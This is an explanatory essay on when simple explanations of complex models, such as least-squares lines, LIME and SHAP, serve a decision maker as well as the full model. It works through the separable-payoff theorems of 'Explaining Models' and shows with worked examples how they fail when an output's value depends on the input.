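# How useful are explanations of a model to a decision maker whose payoff depends jointly on inputs and outputs?

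## What does it mean to explain a model to a decision maker, and what is a separable payoff?

In statistics, economics and machine learning, a model is a rule that links inputs, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, to outputs, such as how much a drug will help. Many models that matter for public decisions are too complicated for the people who must act on them. Examples include a deep neural network and the process by which a job-training scheme raises some people's wages but not others'. Decision makers work instead from an explanation, which is a simpler model, often a regression line, that stands in for the complicated one.

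Yang, Yoder and Zentefis (2025), in *Explaining Models*, treat an explanation as information and ask how much it helps someone choose, whereas economists usually evaluate simple models by how closely they approximate the truth. They prove that for a person who cares about average results and has a "separable" payoff, a least-squares explanation can be as useful as the full model. They call separability a strong condition and state that the result fails without it, but they do not work out how.

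### The decision problem

The decision maker picks one action *a* from a finite set *A*. For instance, a transport regulator might choose between three rules for self-driving cars: no limits, a speed cap or a ban. The payoff u(x, y, a) depends on the input x, the output y and the action. The decision maker knows this function and how often each input occurs (µ₀ in Yang and colleagues' notation). They choose before anyone knows which input will occur, and the same action applies to every input.

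A car owner is in this position when deciding once whether to use the self-driving feature, but not when deciding again at every icy bend. Much of the computer-science literature studies such case-by-case decisions. In *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025), for example, the decision maker sees the features of a case, a model's prediction and an explanation before acting. The prediction there is a hint about some further fact, such as a diagnosis. In the setting of Yang and colleagues, the output matters in itself, because the model drives the car rather than advising the driver.

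The **true model** f is the actual function from inputs to outputs, y = f(x). It may be a neural network, and it may be nonlinear or discontinuous anywhere, as long as its outputs are bounded. If the output is partly random, f(x) can be the average output at input x, but only if the payoff is linear in the output. A decision maker who cares about how much the output varies needs to know more than the average, and in that case Yang and colleagues treat the source of randomness as another input.

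The **intelligible models** Φ are the simple models that the decision maker can understand. A finite list of numbers must specify each one, such as two numbers for a straight line or n + 1 for a polynomial of degree n in one variable. Sums and multiples of intelligible models must also be intelligible, and Φ always includes the constant models, whose output is the same for every input.

### Explainers, and what an explanation leaves open

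An **explainer** Γ is a rule that maps every true model f to an intelligible model Γ(f), called the **explanation**. Yang and colleagues require an explainer to leave an already intelligible model unchanged, so a straight line is its own explanation. They also require it to be linear, so if a coin toss decides between two models, the explanation of the mixture is the average of their two explanations.

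The **least-squares explainer** returns the intelligible model with the smallest mean squared distance from the true model, under a given distribution of inputs. For example, if inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the intelligible models are straight lines, and the true model is f(x) = x², the slope of the least-squares line is the covariance of x and x² divided by the variance of x, which is (1/12)/(1/12) = 1. The line passes through the point of averages (1/2, 1/3), so the explanation is x − 1/6. The **residual**, which is the true model minus the explanation, is x² − x + 1/6.

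Other rules also qualify as explainers. One draws the line through the outputs at the two ends, f(0) and f(1), so its explanation of x² is x. A rule that reports the median output as a constant does not qualify, because the median of a sum is not in general the sum of the medians. Yang and colleagues count two popular machine learning tools, LIME and SHAP, as linear. LIME fits a least-squares approximation around a single input, and SHAP uses a formula from game theory to divide a prediction among the input variables. However, they note that LIME sometimes penalises large coefficients, and it then shrinks even a model that is already a straight line, which breaks the requirement to leave intelligible models unchanged.

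Many true models share the same explanation, and they are the **consistent models**. In the example, adding any multiple of the residual to the line gives another one:

x − 1/6 + c(x² − x + 1/6), for any number c.

With c = 1 this is the original x², and with c = 0 it is the line itself. The multiple c can be arbitrarily large in either direction. At the middle input, x = 1/2, the line gives 1/3, but the consistent model with c = 120 gives about −9.7 and the one with c = −120 gives about 10.3. A decision maker who has only the line cannot tell which of these models is the true one.

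Computer scientists have arrived at much the same idea. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, start from a class of functions that encodes what the user already knows. They keep the functions that match the model's prediction at one data point, and then keep only those that would also have the same explanation there. They call the explanation non-trivial if this last step rules out at least one function, and informative if it narrows down the predictions the model could be making on a random sample of other points. Their test concerns what the user learns about the model's behaviour and doesn't include a payoff.

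Yang and colleagues judge an explanation only by its effect on the decision maker's payoff. They call it **robustly useful** if it raises the payoff that the decision maker can guarantee across all consistent models. Suppose that rejecting a programme pays 0 and that approving it could lose any amount. Before an explanation, the best guarantee is 0. If, after the explanation, approval pays at least 5 under every consistent model, the guarantee rises to 5 and the explanation is robustly useful. If approval loses money under even one consistent model, the guarantee stays at 0, however many others make approval profitable. This standard is severe because it assigns no probabilities to the models, so a far-fetched model counts as much as a plausible one.

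### The separable form

Yang and colleagues call a payoff **separable** if it has the form

u(x, y, a) = w0(a) + x·w1(a) + y·w2(a).

The payoff from each action is a fixed amount plus a weighted sum of the inputs and a weighted sum of the outputs. The weights may differ between actions, but no term multiplies an input by an output.

One can check whether a payoff is separable by holding the action fixed and raising one output by one unit. A separable payoff changes by the matching weight in w2(a), whatever the input is and however high the output already was.

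The paper's first example is treatment choice. A policymaker decides whether to introduce a treatment in a population (a = 1) or not (a = 0). The inputs are people's characteristics, and the output is the pair (y₀, y₁), where y₀ is a person's outcome without the treatment and y₁ is the outcome with it. The payoff is y₀ if a = 0 and y₁ if a = 1. This fits the separable form with w0 and w1 equal to zero, w2(0) = (1, 0) and w2(1) = (0, 1).

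The payoff can be separable even if the treatment helps young people and harms old ones. That variation belongs to the true model, which can be arbitrarily complex, and separability restricts only the payoff. The example does assume that a unit of outcome is worth the same to everyone. More generally, Fan, Qi and Xu (2025) point out in *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare* that using the outcome itself as the measure of welfare in treatment-choice research assumes that people's utility is linear in the outcome, meaning they are risk-neutral.

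### Self-driving cars, with two different outputs

In the second example, a regulator chooses among rules for self-driving cars, such as speed limits, the number of licences, or the areas where the cars may go. California's vehicle regulator, the DMV, for instance, announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) that it may now restrict a manufacturer's fleet size, locations, speeds and operating weather when public safety requires it.

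The inputs are the conditions around the car: weather, traffic, lane markings, visibility. The output is a list with one entry for each rule, where y_a is the expected net benefit of self-driving under rule a, with traffic efficiency and accidents already taken into account. If rule a has a fixed cost c(a), the payoff is y_a − c(a). That is separable. (The formula printed in *Explaining Models* sets this equal to y·w2(a) alone; the fixed cost belongs in the constant, as w0(a) = −c(a).)

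Yet the same paper's introduction describes this model's outputs as the car's speed and navigation. With speed as the output, the payoff is no longer separable, because the harm that a given speed does depends on the weather. *Driving in adverse weather conditions (226 to 237)*, from Britain's Highway Code, warns that stopping distances at least double on wet roads and can be ten times greater in ice and snow.

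Suppose, with invented numbers, that each extra mile per hour adds 3 to the payoff by saving time, and that the added danger subtracts 1 on a dry road, 2 on a wet road and 10 on ice, in line with the stopping distances. The net change is then +2 on a dry road, +1 on a wet road and −7 on ice. A separable payoff has a single weight on speed, so it can't match all three.

The example is separable only because its output is defined as net benefit. This definition puts the interplay of speed and weather inside the true model, which can be arbitrarily complex. That is legitimate, but somebody has to combine the car's behaviour with its consequences, for every road condition and every rule, before anyone fits a line to the result. The regulator then receives an explanation of net benefits rather than of how the car drives.

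### Two ways for separability to break

The speed example has an **input-weighted payoff**, meaning that the payoff is linear in the output but the weight on the output varies with the input. Such payoffs are common in public policy. According to guidance reproduced in a UK Department for Transport think piece on distributional weights, appraisers may weight costs and benefits by who gains or loses, but this is hard in practice and they should also present the unweighted analysis. If household income is an input and a pound of benefit counts double when it goes to a poor household, the weight on the output depends on the input.

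A payoff can also be **nonlinear in the output**, meaning that the value of an extra unit depends on how much there already is. Thresholds have this effect (a bridge either bears the load or collapses), and so does risk aversion. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* on discounting builds this nonlinearity into British policy appraisal through an elasticity, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. It sets the elasticity at 1.0, so an extra pound is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. It also cites an estimate of 1.5, which would make the extra pound worth about 35 per cent as much.

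These two cases show that the same moral concern can break separability in either way. If the model's output is the gain from a policy and prior income is an input, a preference for helping the poor makes the payoff input-weighted. If the output is a person's final consumption, the same preference makes the payoff nonlinear in the output. A payoff can also be both input-weighted and nonlinear. For example, suppose the output is a car's speed and road condition is an input. Braking distance grows roughly with the square of speed, so an extra mile per hour adds more distance at 60 than at 20, and still more on ice.

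A term that is curved in the input alone, such as x², also violates the definition, but this matters little to someone who cares about the average payoff. They know the payoff function and the distribution of inputs, so they can calculate the term's average without knowing anything about the model.

### Average, worst input, worst distribution

The payoff function gives the value of an action at one input. The decision maker also needs a way to judge the action over all inputs, and Yang and colleagues consider three.

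A utilitarian takes the **average payoff** over the known distribution of inputs, E[u(x, f(x), a)]. *Policy Learning with Distributional Welfare* (Cui and Han, 2023) says that most research on treatment choice does the same, but proposes using quantiles of the individual treatment effects because an average can mislead when people differ a great deal. A cautious decision maker might look only at the **worst input**, the one for which the action has the lowest payoff. Yang and colleagues give the example of a policymaker who follows the philosopher John Rawls and cares about the people a programme would leave worst off. A decision maker who is unsure how often each input occurs can list several input distributions, work out the average payoff under each, and judge the action by the **worst of these averages**.

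The choice between these matters even when the decision maker understands the model completely. The figures in the table below are invented. In a usual year, 80 per cent of days are dry, 15 per cent wet and 5 per cent icy. In a year with a hard winter, 60 per cent are dry, 20 per cent wet and 20 per cent icy.

| Rule | Dry | Wet | Ice | Average, usual year | Average, hard winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
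| No limits | 10 | 6 | −20 | 7.9 | 3.2 |
| Speed cap | 5 | 4 | −2 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A regulator who expects a usual year and decides by the average imposes no limits. A regulator who wants a good average in either kind of year imposes the cap, because the lower of its two averages is 3.4, compared with 3.2 for no limits. A regulator who considers only the worst road condition bans the cars.

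Fan and colleagues propose an objective between the average and the worst case, which is to maximise the average outcome among the worst-off fraction α of the population. At α = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as α shrinks towards zero it approaches the worst case. For the days of a usual year with α = 0.1, the measure averages over all of the icy days and a third of the wet ones. No limits then scores −7, the cap 1 and the ban 0. Fan and colleagues show that their measure can also be interpreted in terms of several distributions, as protection against a population that differs from the one in the study.

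This all assumes that the regulator can fill in the table. A regulator who has only an explanation faces a different table for every model consistent with it, and robust usefulness requires a guarantee that holds across all of them. So even a regulator who cares only about averages considers the worst case over models, and one who judges rules by the worst input considers the worst case over both models and road conditions.

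## When is a simple explanation as good as the full model?

Each model consistent with the explanation gives the regulator a different payoff table. Yang and colleagues' main positive result is that these differences do no harm if the payoff is separable, the regulator judges each rule by its average payoff over a known distribution of inputs, and the explanation is the least-squares one for that same distribution. The tables can then differ in every cell, but each rule has the same average payoff in all of them.

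### The theorems and their proofs

Let U(f, a) = E[u(x, f(x), a)] be the average payoff from action a when the true model is f. Let U(f) be the highest average payoff over all actions, which is what someone who fully understood the true model could expect to get.

**Theorem 1.** If the payoff is separable and two true models f and g have the same least-squares explanation, then U(f, a) = U(g, a) for every action a.

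The first half of the proof concerns least squares. Call the explanation φ and the residual r = f − φ, and suppose that the residual has an average m other than zero. Adding the constant m to φ gives another intelligible model, because Φ contains the constants and all sums of its members. The mean squared distance of this new model from f is

E[(r − m)²] = E[r²] − 2m·E[r] + m² = E[r²] − m²,

which is smaller than E[r²]. That is impossible, because φ was already the closest intelligible model. So m must be zero, and the explanation has the same mean output as the true model. Yang and colleagues put this geometrically. The least-squares explainer is an orthogonal projection, which means that the residual multiplied by any intelligible model averages to zero, and the constant 1 is an intelligible model.

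The second half concerns the payoff. Averaging the separable form over the inputs gives

U(f, a) = w0(a) + E[x]·w1(a) + E[f(x)]·w2(a).

An action's average payoff depends on the true model f only through its mean output E[f(x)]. Since f and g share an explanation, both have that explanation's mean, so every action has the same average payoff under f and g.

When the output is a list, the first half has to hold for each entry separately. The proof in *Explaining Models* uses only the constant model 1, which is enough when there is one output. In the treatment example, with outcomes (y₀, y₁), the constant models (1, 0) and (0, 1) must both be intelligible. Otherwise the result can fail. Suppose the decision maker understood only models that give the same constant in both entries. A treatment that raises everyone's outcome from 0 to 10 would have the least-squares explanation (5, 5), so the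 treatment would look useless.

**Corollary 1.** For every action, the lowest average payoff across all consistent models equals the average payoff under the true model. A decision maker who picks the action whose lowest average payoff is highest therefore gets U(f).

This follows because all the models consistent with the explanation give the same average. But it describes a sophisticated decision maker, who considers every one of those models and prepares for the worst. The next theorem shows that the decision maker doesn't need to do this.

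**Theorem 2.** A decision maker who mistakes the least-squares explanation for the true model, and chooses the best action on that basis, also gets U(f).

An explainer leaves intelligible models unchanged, so φ is its own explanation and is one of the consistent models. By Theorem 1, U(φ, a) = U(f, a) for every action, so the same action is best under both φ and f. Yang and colleagues call this theorem "OLS (ordinary least squares) is All You Need".

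### A worked example

Suppose x is uniform on [0, 1], the model is f(x) = x², and the explanation is the straight line x − 1/6. The model's mean output is 1/3, and the line's is 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3. If adopting a programme pays y − 0.3, where y is the model's output, and declining it pays 0, then adopting is right because it pays 1/3 − 0.3 = 1/30 on average. Someone who believes the line calculates the same average and also adopts.

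The line is still wrong about particular inputs. Adopting loses money wherever x is below 0.548 under the true model, but only below 0.467 under the line. Someone using the line to decide input by input would make mistakes between those two points, but here one action covers all inputs and the errors cancel.

Other lines do worse, including the tangent to x² at x = 0.5, which is x − 1/4, and the line through the two endpoints, which is x.

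| Model | Mean output | Average payoff from adopting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| True model, x² | 0.333 | 0.033 | Adopt |
| Least-squares line, x − 1/6 | 0.333 | 0.033 | Adopt |
| Tangent at 0.5, x − 1/4 | 0.25 | −0.05 | Decline |
| Line through the ends, x | 0.5 | 0.2 | Adopt |

The three lines are parallel, so a good explanation differs from a bad one here only in its height. The line through the ends leads to the right choice by luck. If the cost were 0.4 instead of 0.3, declining would be right, but that line would still make adopting look worth 0.1.

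A more careful reader of the tangent line does no better. The models x − 1/4 + c(x − 1/2)² all have this tangent, and their mean is 1/4 + c/12. Setting c = 1 gives x², but c could be any number, so the reader could lose any amount by adopting. The best guaranteed payoff is therefore still 0, which the reader gets by declining. The least-squares line raises this guarantee to 1/30.

### What an explainer may discard

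The same reasoning gives a condition for any linear explainer Γ. Suppose k is a model that Γ maps to zero. Since Γ is linear, adding k to a model leaves its explanation unchanged, and the models consistent with an explanation φ are exactly those of the form φ + k. Under a separable payoff,

U(φ + k, a) = U(φ, a) + E[k(x)]·w2(a).

If every such k has mean zero, the last term vanishes and both theorems hold for Γ as they do for least squares. If some k has a mean that changes an action's payoff, even slightly, then multiples of k can change that payoff by any amount in either direction, and the guarantee for that action falls to minus infinity. By the standard of robust usefulness, an explainer therefore gives no guarantee for an action unless it determines that action's average payoff exactly. Yang and colleagues mention the zero-mean condition in passing when they explain why least squares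 works. It requires everything the explainer maps to zero to have an expected output of zero.

Like least squares, a rule that gives the line the correct mean and the slope f(1) − f(0) meets this condition. For f(x) = x⁴, whose mean is 1/5, the least-squares line is 0.8x − 0.2 and the second line is x − 0.3. The second line fits worse, but it also has mean 1/5 and leads to the same choices, so the theorems don't depend on closeness of fit.

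### LIME

Yang and colleagues class LIME and SHAP as linear explainers, but linearity alone does not preserve the mean.

LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, *Why Should I Trust You?*, 2016) generates variations on a case, runs the model on them, and makes a local least-squares fit that gives more weight to variations closer to the case. The residual therefore averages to zero under those local weights, but generally not over the population. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that local fidelity does not imply global fidelity.

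The size of the problem depends on how wide the neighbourhood is. Suppose a simplified LIME explains x² at x = 0.5, giving equal weight to all inputs within a distance h and none to the rest. The fitted line is x − 1/4 + h²/3, which approaches the tangent as h shrinks and is the full least-squares line at h = 0.5. With h = 0.1, the line's mean is 0.253, and someone who relies on it would decline. The mean passes 0.3 only when h exceeds about 0.39, when the neighbourhood covers more than three quarters of all inputs. Explaining a different case doesn't help, because the tangent at any point t has mean t − t², which is never more than 1/4.

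The width of LIME's kernel, the function that sets the weights, varies in practice. The experiments in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) used a width of 0.1 to keep LIME local. The default for tabular data is much wider. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) gives it as √(0.75d) for d features, where distance is measured by the number of features on which a variation falls into a different range from the case. Under this formula, a variation that differs on every feature still gets a weight of e^(−2/3), about half that of a variation that differs on none.

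Even a wide kernel is not enough, because LIME draws each feature independently. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that two features may be highly correlated in the data but show no correlation in the samples. Suppose the true model is x₁·x₂ and the two inputs always equal the same value x, which is uniform on [0, 1]. The mean output is again 1/3. With independent draws it is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and a line fitted to those draws, even with equal weights, is x₁/2 + x₂/2 − 1/4. On the inputs that actually occur, this equals x − 1/4, which is the same tangent line as before and leads the decision maker to the same wrong choice.

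LIME's users may not see the mean at all. Garreau and von Luxburg note that in practice tabular LIME uses only the feature coefficients, not the intercept. The omission matters to someone with a separable payoff who cares about the average, because the intercept sets the height of the line.

Two other departures from the theory matter less. The first is feature selection. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that, without it, LIME's explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations. The version in the original paper first picks a limited number of features by a separate procedure. Since that choice depends on the model, the rule as a whole is not linear in general. The second departure is LIME's optional penalty on large coefficients. A penalty on slopes alone does not change the mean. For example, halving the slope of the least-squares line for x² and refitting the intercept gives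 x/2 + 1/12, which still has mean 1/3. In the default tabular version, the penalty has almost no effect because its strength is 1 and there are 5,000 samples.

### SHAP

SHAP comes closer to what this decision maker needs. It starts from a base value, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) define in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* as the model's expected output when none of the features are known. SHAP then divides the difference between the base value and the output for a particular case among the features. For x² at x = 0.9, the base value is 0.333 and the single feature's contribution is 0.81 − 0.333 = 0.477. Subtracting the cost of 0.3 from the base value gives the decision maker's average payoff.

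The 0.477 is an amount and not a slope. Lundberg and Lee's explanation is linear in switches that turn each feature on or off, not in the features themselves. Someone who read it as the line 0.333 + 0.477x would calculate a mean of about 0.57. SHAP therefore fits the definition of an explainer only loosely, and the safe way to use it for this purpose is to read the base value and ignore the rest. (The formula that Lundberg and Lee print for linear models gives the base value as the model's intercept b. For the contributions to add up to the output, as they require, it has to be the mean output.)

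SHAP's base value is only as good as the reference it uses for missing features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists several common references, including a vector of zeros, the average input and a sample of the data. For x², these give base values of 0, 0.25 and, with a large enough sample, 0.333. The average input gives the wrong base value here because the output at the average input differs from the average output. Lundberg and Lee offer that shortcut only under the assumption that the model is linear. The choice of sample also matters, because the theorems require the distribution that the decision maker will face. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) notes that changing the background dataset changes the distribution that SHAP approximates.

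An explanation's units can also mislead a decision maker. The documentation for SHAP's *waterfall plot*, a chart that starts at the base value and adds the contributions one by one, uses an XGBoost classifier that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. By default, SHAP explains such classifiers in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), not probabilities. Suppose half the population has a probability of 0.5 and half has 0.9. The odds are 1 and 9, so the base value, which is the average log-odds, corresponds to odds of 3, or a probability of 0.75. The true average probability is 0.7. If the payoff from adopting is the probability minus 0.72, declining is right, but a decision maker who relied on the converted base value would adopt.

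### Less than separability is enough

The proof of Theorem 1 never uses the fact that the input enters the payoff linearly. Replace the first two terms with any function v(x, a) that has a finite average:

u(x, y, a) = v(x, a) + y·w2(a).

The average payoff is then E[v(x, a)] + E[f(x)]·w2(a). The first term does not involve the model and the second is the same as before, so both theorems and the corollary still hold.

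For example, suppose the cost of adopting is 0.9x² instead of a flat 0.3. The payoff y − 0.9x² isn't separable by the definition in *Explaining Models*. But the average cost is still 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3, so the average payoff from adopting is still 1/30 under both the true model and the least-squares line. However, the decision maker needs to know more about the inputs than before. The average input would be enough to calculate the average cost if the cost were linear in x, but here the cost at the average input is 0.225, which is too low.

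Theorem 2 also holds when the payoff includes a term that is the same for every action, however that term depends on inputs and outputs, because it cannot change which action is best. Suppose y² is added to the payoff whether or not the decision maker adopts. Its average is 0.2 under x² and about 0.194 under the line, so a decision maker who uses the line slightly misjudges their payoff but still chooses correctly. Theorem 1 and Corollary 1 fail in this case because consistent models no longer give the same payoffs.

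The mean output alone determines the average payoff from an action only if a unit of output is worth the same at every input and every level of output. Suppose output rises by one unit in one group of inputs and falls by one unit in another, equally common group. The mean stays the same, so the average payoff must too, which requires a unit of output to be worth the same in both groups. Since the groups and their starting levels were arbitrary, this must hold for all inputs and output levels.

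### The mean alone would do

The theorems also show less than they seem to. Yang and colleagues stress that least squares gives the full-information payoff even when the set of intelligible models is very limited. For a single output, the smallest set they allow contains only the constants. With that set, the least-squares explanation of x² is 1/3, which leads to the same choice as the line.

The decision maker needs the slope of the line x − 1/6 only to calculate the mean from the intercept, −1/6. If the same line is written as 1/3 + (x − 1/2), the first term is the mean, and the slope is not needed. Even 1/3 − 5(x − 1/2), which slopes steeply in the wrong direction, would serve this decision maker equally well. Similarly, the decision maker uses the 21 coefficients of a regression on 20 inputs only to calculate a single mean.

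With several outputs, the decision maker needs at most one mean for each. In the treatment example, they need only the difference between two means, E[y₁] − E[y₀], which is the average treatment effect. Yang and colleagues note that many empirical studies avoid assumptions about how effects vary from person to person and focus on estimating this average. Such a study omits nothing relevant to the decision of a policymaker who has a separable payoff and cares about the average. The slopes matter when an extra unit of output is worth more at some inputs than at others.

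## What goes wrong when the value of an output depends on the input?

A policymaker who runs a job-training scheme may value an extra pound of wages more when it goes to someone with poor prospects. The payoff is then input-weighted and has the form

u(x, y, a) = v(x, a) + y·w(x, a).

The weight w causes problems here because it varies with the input, which it does not do in a separable payoff. The term v still causes none.

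The two positive theorems of Yang and colleagues fail for some input-weighted payoffs. Other input-weighted payoffs are as safe as separable ones, and which payoffs are safe depends on what the decision maker can understand.

### Which weights are safe

The average payoff from an action is

U(f, a) = E[v(x, a)] + E[w(x, a)·f(x)].

The last term multiplies the weight by the model's output at each input and averages the products. Mathematicians call this the inner product of w and f, and they call two functions orthogonal if their inner product is zero. Writing the true model as the explanation plus the residual, f = φ + r, gives

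E[w·f] = E[w·φ] + E[w·r].

Anyone who has the explanation can calculate E[w·φ]. This equals the true average payoff exactly when the weight is orthogonal to the residual.

Least squares makes the residual r orthogonal to every intelligible model, for the same reason that it gives the residual a mean of zero. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) point out in *Models as Approximations, Part I* that such orthogonality results from the fitting and is not an assumption about the true function. So if w is an intelligible model, E[w·r] is zero whatever the true model is.

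If w is not an intelligible model, some true model breaks the result. To find one, fit the weight itself by least squares and write w = ŵ + d, where ŵ is the closest intelligible model and d is the unexplained part of the weight. Now let the true model be d. It is orthogonal to all intelligible models, so its explanation is zero, and someone who relies on the explanation calculates E[w·0] = 0. The true figure is

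E[w·d] = E[ŵ·d] + E[d²] = E[d²],

which is positive.

**Criterion.** The least-squares explanation preserves an action's average payoff for every true model exactly when the action's weight is itself an intelligible model.

If every action passes this test, the theorems hold as before. Separable payoffs always pass, because their weights are constants and Φ always contains the constants. These are the payoffs that are safe for all decision makers, however little they understand, and more payoffs become safe for those who understand more.

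For a decision maker who understands straight lines, a linear explanation gives the correct expected payoff when the payoff is x·y, but not when it is x²·y. The table shows this for the true model x² and its explanation x − 1/6, with inputs uniform on [0, 1].

| Payoff | Average under x² | Average under x − 1/6 |
|---|---|---|
| y | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| x·y | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| x²·y | 1/5 = 0.200 | 7/36 ≈ 0.194 |

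When the payoff is x·y, its average also depends on the slope of the line. The models 0.5 and x have the same mean output, but the average of x·y is 1/4 under the first and 1/3 under the second. If adopting a programme costs 0.3, the decision maker should decline under the first model and adopt under the second. In general, with inputs uniform on [0, 1], the average of x·y is half the mean output plus one twelfth of the least-squares slope.

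When the payoff is x·y, a linear explanation of the model needs the least-squares slope. A line with the correct mean and the slope f(1) − f(0) was good enough for a separable payoff. For the true model x⁴, that line is x − 0.3, and it gives an average x·y of 0.183. The true average is 1/6, or about 0.167, and the least-squares line 0.8x − 0.2 gives the same value. If adopting costs 0.175, someone using the line x − 0.3 would adopt when they should decline.

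Few real weights are linear functions of the input. For the transport regulator, an extra mile per hour is worth 2 on a dry road, 1 on a wet road and −7 on ice. If these conditions are numbered 0, 1 and 2, no straight line fits the weights, because they fall by 1 from dry to wet and by 8 from wet to ice. Suppose a self-driving car goes 1 mph faster than human drivers on dry and wet roads but 7 mph faster on ice, where people slow down and the car does not. With each condition as frequent as in a usual year, the least-squares line through these speed differences is as follows.

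| Road | Share of days | Value of 1 mph | True extra speed | Extra speed on the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 80% | +2 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Wet | 15% | +1 | 1 | 2.67 |
| Ice | 5% | −7 | 7 | 4.50 |

The average extra speed is 1.3 mph in both columns. But the true average payoff from allowing the car is −0.70, and the line makes it appear to be +0.18, because it spreads the excess speed on ice over the wet days, where speed does some good. A regulator who could understand a separate figure for each road condition would not have this problem, because the weights 2, 1 and −7 would then be an intelligible model.

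An explanation can also leave out an input. In an example from *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021), a regulator can understand only the projection of a prediction rule onto one of two covariates. By the criterion above, this regulator is exposed whenever the value of an output depends on the other covariate.

Someone who takes the explanation at face value needs slightly less than the criterion requires. They can choose correctly between two actions if they know the difference between the average payoffs, so it is enough for the difference between the two weights to be an intelligible model. A term common to both actions, such as x²·y, cancels out of this difference and doesn't affect the choice.

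### One explanation, two right answers

The smallest example of the failure uses the function

g(x) = 6x² − 6x + 1,

with x uniform on [0, 1]. Its mean is 2 − 3 + 1 = 0, and the average of x·g(x) is 3/2 − 2 + 1/2 = 0. It is therefore orthogonal to every straight line, and adding any multiple of it to a model leaves the least-squares line unchanged. (It is six times the residual of x².)

Suppose x ranks people by hardship, with the worst-off at 1, and the output is the wage gain from a training scheme in thousands of pounds. Under a flat model, everyone gains 0.5. Subtracting 0.5·g(x) from it gives a humped model,

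0.5 − 0.5·g(x) = 3x(1 − x),

under which people in the middle gain up to 0.75 and people at either end gain nothing. Both models have the same explanation, which is the constant 0.5.

A policymaker who counts everyone equally and pays 0.4 per person gets 0.10 from adopting the scheme under either model. Now suppose the policymaker counts only people with x above 0.8, giving them a weight of 5 and everyone else a weight of 0. Adopting then pays this group's average gain minus 0.4, and declining pays 0. The group's average gain is 0.5 under the flat model. Under the humped model it is 0.5 − 0.24 = 0.26, because g averages 0.48 over the group. Adopting is therefore worth 0.10 if the flat model is true and −0.14 if the humped model is true.

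Reading the explanation differently can't fix this, because any procedure that starts from the constant 0.5 leads to the same action in both cases. Adopting loses 0.14 if the humped model is true, and declining gives up 0.10 if the flat model is true. Choosing by coin toss only spreads the expected loss across the two cases.

The size and direction of the error depend on which people count. If only people with x above t count, the average of g over them is t(2t − 1). The payoff from adopting under the flat model is 0.10 in every row below.

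| Who counts | Average gain, humped model | Payoff from adopting, humped model |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| x above 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| x above 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| x above 0.8 | 0.26 | −0.14 |
| x above 0.95 | 0.07 | −0.33 |

With this pair of models, the right choice changes at about t = 0.65, so a policymaker who cares about the worst-off half of the population happens to be safe, but one who cares about the worst-off third is not.

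The worst-off half are safe under these two models only by coincidence, since a weight that jumps at 0.5 is not a straight line either. The function 20x³ − 30x² + 12x − 1 is also orthogonal to every line, and its average over the upper half is −0.125. Adding it to 0.5 gives a third model with the explanation 0.5. Under this model, the worst-off half gain 0.375 on average, which is less than the cost of 0.4.

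Ignoring four fifths of the population is extreme. A more moderate policymaker might count everyone but give the worst-off fifth double weight. The weighted gain is then 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.60 under the flat model and 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.552 under the humped one. The gap between the models shrinks from 0.24 to 0.048, and it affects the decision only if the cost lies between the two gains, for example at 0.58.

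### How large the error is

The fitted part of the weight, ŵ, is orthogonal to the residual, so only the unexplained part d contributes to the error:

U(f, a) − U(φ, a) = E[w·r] = E[d·r].

The error in an action's average payoff is the inner product of the part of the weight that the intelligible models miss and the part of the true model that they miss. The error is zero if either part is zero, or if the two parts are uncorrelated, as with the humped model and the weight that jumps at 0.5.

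The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the average of a product never exceeds the product of the root-mean-squares, gives a limit:

|U(f, a) − U(φ, a)| ≤ √E[d²] · √E[r²].

In the example where only x above 0.8 counts, the best straight-line fit to the weight is 4.8x − 1.4, and its residual has a root-mean-square of √2.08, about 1.44. The residual of the humped model, −0.5·g(x), has a root-mean-square of √0.05, about 0.22. The product of the two, about 0.32, limits the size of the error. The actual error is −0.24 because the correlation between the residuals is about −0.74. The error reaches the limit when the residuals are proportional. For the payoff x²·y and the true model x², both residuals are x² − x + 1/6, and the error is 1/180, which is the small gap in the last row of the first table.

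The formula also implies that, when declining has a payoff of zero, someone who believes the explanation and chooses wrongly loses no more than the error in the estimated payoff from adopting.

An expression of the same form appears in a different problem in econometrics. *Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2021) studies the bias that arises when a regression leaves out a variable that influences both a treatment and its outcome. For quantities that are weighted averages of a regression function, such as the average treatment effect, the paper shows that this bias equals the average product of two errors, one in the regression and one in the weights. It then splits the bias into a correlation and terms that measure how much the missing variable could explain.

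Chernozhukov and colleagues also give an example in which the missing variable explains all the remaining variation in both treatment and outcome but causes no bias. The treatment depends on the variable's square and the outcome on the variable itself, and the variable is uncorrelated with its square because its distribution is symmetric. This is the same kind of coincidence as with the worst-off half.

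The decision maker here is better placed than the analyst in that problem, who has to judge both errors. A decision maker who knows their own payoff and the distribution of inputs can calculate the unexplained part of the weight exactly before seeing any explanation, so only the residual is unknown.

They can also work out how much a richer set of intelligible models would help. The weight that is 5 above 0.8 and 0 elsewhere has a variance of 4. A straight line leaves 2.08 of this unexplained, a quadratic 0.93, a cubic 0.75 and a fourth-degree polynomial 0.72. Moving from lines to quadratics removes more than half of the unexplained variance, and it would distinguish the flat model from the humped one. Higher degrees help much less, and no polynomial reproduces a jump exactly.

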